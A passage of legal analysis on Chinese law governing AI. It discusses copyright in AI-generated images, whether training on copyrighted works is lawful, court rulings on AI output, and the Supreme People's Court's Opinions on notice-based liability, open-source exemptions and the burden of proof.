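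The leading case in favour of protection is Li v. Liu, which the Beijing Internet Court (2025) listed first in *涉人工智能典型案例*, its collection of typical AI cases. In February 2023 the plaintiff, Li, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photorealistic close-up of a young woman at dusk. Li chose the model, set the parameters, and wrote prompts for what the picture should include and negative prompts for what it should leave out. Li posted the picture on the social network Xiaohongshu, and a few days later the defendant, Liu, used it without Li's watermark to illustrate an online article.

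The judges had the model rerun and saw that changing individual prompts or parameters changed the picture. They concluded that Li's choices had shaped the image and expressed Li's own taste, so it was a work of art under the Copyright Law. Only people and organisations can be authors, so the model could not be one, and the copyright belonged to Li. In November 2023 the court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

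The experiment shows only that Li's settings affected the picture, not that Li could foresee how. Changing the "seed", a number that starts the program's random process, also changes the picture, but few people would call picking a number creative. Li's repeated adjustments gave the court a better reason, because Li looked at the results and kept revising towards a particular image.

Other plaintiffs have lost for lack of records. A court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, rejected a designer's copyright claim over AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair. The designer could not recreate the pictures and had not kept a record of making them. In June 2026 Merits & Tree reported a similar ruling from the Guangzhou Internet Court, which held that an AI illustration was not a work because the plaintiff had not sufficiently proved the creative process.

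These refusals are consistent with Li v. Liu, because in all three cases a person could have owned the copyright by proving enough creative input. The courts have not settled how much is enough. Someone who types "fox in winter" and keeps the first result probably has too little, and someone who revises the prompt 60 times and saves every version may well have enough. Judges in Beijing and Guangzhou could easily disagree about cases between these two.

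The drafters said they did not settle it because scholars and judges were far from agreeing and no country had yet set a rule on the question. The first reason is sound, and Supreme People's Court Monitor also attributes the gaps to a lack of consensus inside the SPC. The second is doubtful, because Britain's 1988 copyright statute included a rule for computer-generated works without a human author. It treated the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author.

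### Is it legal to train AI on copyrighted works?

A developer has to copy a drawing before training a model on it. Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng (2026) warn in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, that loading, analysing and storing works on a server may well infringe the right of reproduction. The developer would then need the copyright holder's permission or a legal exception.

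The exceptions are in Article 24 of the Copyright Law, which lists 12 uses that need neither permission nor payment. The most promising ones for a developer fit badly:

- Personal study covers an individual reader, and a company building a commercial product is not one.
- Quotation has to introduce, comment on or explain something.
- The exception for teaching and research lets teachers and researchers make a small number of copies for their own use, while a developer may copy millions of works.

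A thirteenth item adds "other circumstances", but only those provided for in statutes and State Council regulations. Even a listed use must not interfere with the normal use of the work or unreasonably harm its owner. A Chinese judge has to find an item on the list before excusing AI training as fair use, whereas an American judge can weigh four open-ended factors. Ma Yide and Wang Ting (2025), in *人工智能训练数据版权侵权风险规制*, count the list's poor fit with AI training among the weaknesses of China's current rules.

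The drafters disagreed about how to treat training on copyrighted works. According to An, one side wanted to treat it as fair use, or simply as no infringement. They compared training to human learning and argued that it does not disturb the normal sale of works and usually does not reproduce them. They added that rights holders are too scattered for developers to ask each one. If a developer needed 10 million pictures and spent only five minutes on each permission, one person working full time would need more than 400 years. Liu Yunkai (2025) similarly argues in *人工智能训练作品的著作权合理使用进路* that training creates a risk of infringement but does not damage the value of works or their owners' legitimate interests.

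The other side replied that a model can sometimes reproduce a work from its training data or generate something that competes with it. They also thought a single answer would be too crude, because a university's research model and a company's commercial one may deserve different treatment. Finally, they argued that the uses permitted by the Copyright Law and its regulations do not cover training.

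That last argument is the hardest for a court to overcome, although the SPC once tried to loosen the list. In 2011, it issued opinions telling courts they could recognise fair use in special circumstances where technological innovation and commercial development required it, after weighing factors much like the American ones. An earlier draft of the 2020 revision to the statute ended the list with an open category, but the legislature chose to require a statute or State Council regulation for any further exception. The SPC would struggle to justify the 2011 approach now, at least for a use as large as AI training.

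A judge could also reach the same result by holding that training does not use a work in the copyright sense, so the developer needs no exception. Li An (2024), in *机器学习的版权规则*, defends this view for models that do not learn the expression in works. For models that do, Li An would excuse learning from the general public's expression, with a right for owners to opt out, but would require permission to imitate individual authors. This division is sensible, though only the rule for the first kind of model fits easily into the present statute. Li An proposes adding the exception for general expression to the list of permitted uses.

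### What have courts said about training and output?

Courts have said more about what AI systems produce than about how developers train them. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026) compares three judgments on output, from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai. The first is the Guangzhou Internet Court's ruling on the superhero Ultraman. The rights holder also asked the court to order the defendant to delete Ultraman from its training data. The court refused because the defendant had not trained the model itself, so the judgment did not decide whether training a model on Ultraman material is lawful.

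The Zhejiang dispute, also about Ultraman, came closer to the question. Users of an AI platform had uploaded pictures of the character to train small add-on models, which other users could use to generate more pictures. The Hangzhou courts held the platform liable in 2024 for helping its users infringe, because the character was so famous that the platform should have noticed what they were doing. The judges were more lenient about training, suggesting that it could be fair use if nobody showed that the developer aimed to exploit a work's original expression, disturbed its normal use or unreasonably harmed its owner. These criteria are sensible, but they do not identify which item on the statutory list the developer could rely on.

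An older case shows how the list can affect large-scale copying. Google scanned a Chinese novelist's entire book for its book search, which showed readers only short extracts. Courts in Beijing accepted the extracts but held that scanning the whole book infringed copyright. In 2013, the appeal judges left open the possibility that full copying could be fair use, but found that Google had not proved its copying was. AI developers could argue that a model, unlike a book search, usually shows the reader no extract. Copyright owners could answer that Google at least sent readers to the book.

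The most direct challenge to AI training came from four illustrators, who accused the companies behind an image generator on Xiaohongshu of training it on their drawings. The Beijing Internet Court heard the case in June 2024 but had not published a judgment a year later, which suggests that judges find the question difficult.

### Can reference cases fill the gaps?

For now, the SPC plans to guide lower courts on both questions through reference cases and the Court Answers Platform. The adjudication committee fully approved this plan, according to People's Court Daily. The newspaper stresses that judges still have law to apply when a question is left open. Sun also supports the plan, because rules made too early could become rigid.

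The plan suits the question of originality better than the question of training. Whether a picture is original depends on what the user did, and a dozen reference cases with different facts would give judges a good sense of how much input is enough. The main difficulty with training is that the statute lists the exceptions to copyright, and a reference case cannot add one without conflicting with the statute. The SPC could still choose cases in which judges held that training was not a copyright use.

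The 2023 agency rules on generative AI forbid developers to infringe intellectual property rights when training models, but do not specify which training infringes. If the records that a developer produces under Article 12 of the Opinions lead a rights owner to add a claim about the training, the judge will have to rule on it.

### Did the SPC rewrite the notice rule?

The objection that the SPC made new law is most serious for Article 7. The legislature wrote Civil Code Article 1195 for infringing users, and the SPC extended it to AI-generated falsehoods that no user asked for. An objector can add that when the legislature wanted a rule to cover similar cases, it said so in the Code, as it did when it extended the protection of likenesses to voices. Article 1195 contains no such extension to machine-generated content, and the SPC has no power to amend the Code.

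Scholars had raised related objections before the Opinions. Like the law firm Zhong Lun, *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* treats the provider as both producer and platform, and gives it a duty to review what the service generates. Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (2026), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构*, argue that one traditional safe harbour cannot work for all output because the risks vary too much. They would sort output by how closely it follows the user's input. They see a high risk of infringement when output barely changes the input, and would require the provider to warn users and promptly block the content in those cases. The SPC did not make such distinctions in Article 7.

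The SPC could argue in its defence that analogy is a normal way for civil courts to fill gaps. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, points out that Chinese and foreign courts have long extended the rules for companies that store users' files to newer online services. Xiong thinks they should do the same for generative AI, despite the differences. He would also require more than deletion from AI companies. If a particular prompt reliably produces infringing content, the necessary measures could include changing the model's parameters. Xiong writes about copyright, whereas Article 7 covers reputation, privacy and other personality rights, but his reasoning applies fairly well to those rights too.

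But the earlier extensions were smaller, because a storage service and a newer kind of host both carry material that someone else chose to post.

The SPC's best defence is that Article 7 adds little to the Civil Code, as long as it only makes companies liable for ignoring notices. A company that ignores a well-documented complaint is already at fault under Article 1165 of the Code, so this defence does not depend on the analogy.

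It would add much more to existing law if a prompt response protected the company from all liability. The accountant could then recover nothing for the contract she lost before she notified the company, even if the company's own tests had shown that its chatbot often invented convictions. The Code gives her a claim for that carelessness, and only the legislature can remove that claim.

The objection is therefore a strong one against granting immunity before a notice arrives, but it gives little reason to reject a duty to act on notices. The text of Article 7 allows judges to avoid the conflict by not treating the notice rule as a complete safe harbour.

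### Is the open-source exemption new law?

The article on open-source software contains a general rule and a specific one. Under the general rule, judges should consider the type of licence, its restrictions, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed, and should give "appropriate" exemptions from liability. The specific rule covers people who provide, free of charge and as open source, some of the code modules needed to develop AI software. If they have publicly explained the code's functions and safety risks, courts "may" find them not liable when someone else's use of the code leads to an infringement.

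The exemption mostly describes how fault liability already works, so the objection that a court cannot exempt anyone from a statute is fairly weak here. For example, a volunteer might publish a free face-recognition module with a warning that it performs badly in the dark. A company then builds it into a door lock without testing it at night, and a burglar gets in. The volunteer took reasonable care, earned nothing and had no control over the lock. An reports that the drafters also relied on the lack of profit and control, and Shen Weixing gave much the same explanation on state television. The word "may" also lets a judge impose liability on a volunteer who hid a known flaw.

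The exemption could not change the outcome where a statute imposes no-fault liability. If the lock itself is defective, its maker cannot avoid product liability by pointing out that the faulty code was free.

Its limits are less clear for large companies. A firm may give its model away and earn money by running it for paying customers, so "free" does not always mean that the firm gains nothing. A complete AI model also may not count as "some of the code modules", since it consists mainly of parameters, not code. A company that published a whole model might then have to rely on the general rule, which offers less.

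You Yunting (2026), in *最高院出台新规：开源AI软件如何做风险披露才能真正免责？*, questions whether China's leading open models meet the disclosure condition. You, a lawyer, looked up the licences of four of them:

| Model | Licence terms You found |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Standard MIT licence of two paragraphs, including a disclaimer |
| GLM-5.3 | Three clauses, including a disclaimer |
| Kimi-K3 | Five clauses, including a disclaimer |
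| Qwen3.8-27B | Standard Apache 2.0 licence with three disclaimers |

Under the disclaimers, the developer in effect guarantees nothing and accepts no liability. According to You, none of the licences explains AI risks such as hallucinations, infringing output or deepfakes, or describes what the model is for. He suggests adding the intended uses, known technical limits, prohibited uses, a way to report flaws and advice for companies that deploy the model. He thinks developers kept their licences short to win users quickly and avoid worrying those users' lawyers.

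This is useful advice, but the licences alone don't prove that the developers fail the condition. The SPC requires a public explanation, which doesn't have to be in the licence. Developers often describe a model's abilities and weaknesses in a technical report or on its download page, and a court could accept that. A disclaimer that only assigns the risk to users, without describing it, is still a poor substitute.

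### Did the SPC change the burden of proof?

Article 12, on proof in copyright cases, may have changed the law more than the open-source exemption did. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told An that the developer's duty to account for its training was the most groundbreaking part of the intellectual property rules and amounted to compulsory disclosure.

The SPC can defend this change to the burden of proof as an adaptation of the usual test of access and similarity, in which the owner no longer has to show access. It is a real shift in favour of copyright owners, but a reasonable one because developers hold the records. However, the SPC made the change in guidance, and a developer could argue on appeal that it belongs in a statute or at least in a judicial interpretation.

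### What would need legislation?

Many of the measures in the scholars' draft AI laws are beyond the power of any court, so the SPC could not have introduced them even in a formal judicial interpretation.

| Measure | What stands in the SPC's way | Who could introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for high-risk AI | The Administrative Licensing Law gives courts no power to create permits | The legislature or the State Council |
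| A national AI regulator | Courts cannot set up government agencies | The legislature or the State Council |
| New administrative fines for AI companies | The Administrative Penalty Law gives courts no power to create them | The legislature or the State Council; ministries, for small fines |
| No-fault or presumed-fault liability for chatbots | The Civil Code requires a statute | The legislature |
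| A copyright exception for training | The Copyright Law requires a statute or a State Council regulation | The legislature or the State Council |
| A new AI crime | Only a statute can define crimes | The legislature |

The State Council could therefore settle the training question without waiting for an AI law by adding an exception to the regulations under the Copyright Law. That would be easier than passing a statute, but the ministries that represent publishers would still have to agree with those that represent the AI industry.

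A more ambitious scheme would probably need a statute, because a court can decide whether one developer owes one illustrator money but cannot set up a payment system for every illustrator in China. Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024) propose such a scheme in *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*. It would let developers train on works without permission, provided they disclosed information, honored opt-outs by owners, did not profit directly from the works and paid collective compensation. They would not have to make the model "unlearn" a work later. At the output stage, developers would keep their protection from liability by handling complaints, removing duplicate works from the data and filtering on request.

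### Published criticism and the first tests

Fang lists the two copyright gaps and the vague standard for judging fault among the weaknesses of the Opinions. He also says the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models are hard to apply. This criticism is reasonable for closed models, because the SPC asked judges to distinguish them from open ones but gave only open-source developers an exemption.

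Cheng asks how judges will measure a "reasonable scope" for using personal information and the "necessary measures" a company must take after a notice. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a rule based on fault, since no list can cover every way of being careless. The missing deadline in Article 7 is easier to criticise, because the SPC could have suggested a number of days for ordinary complaints and a shorter period for something like a fake sex video, while letting judges depart from these limits for good reason.

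Companies can respond to the Opinions faster than courts can. You expected developers to update their licences soon after the release. A court normally has three months to decide a simple civil case and six months for an ordinary one, with extensions possible. An ordinary case accepted on 7 September 2026 could therefore stay at first instance until March 2027. Cases already before the courts can test the Opinions sooner, because the SPC was explaining statutes that already applied to them.

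Baidu's application for a retrial in the case it lost to the lawyer Li Xiaoliang would be an especially useful test, because a court that reopened the case would have to decide whether the Nanjing courts' requirement that Baidu check AI answers is compatible with Article 7.
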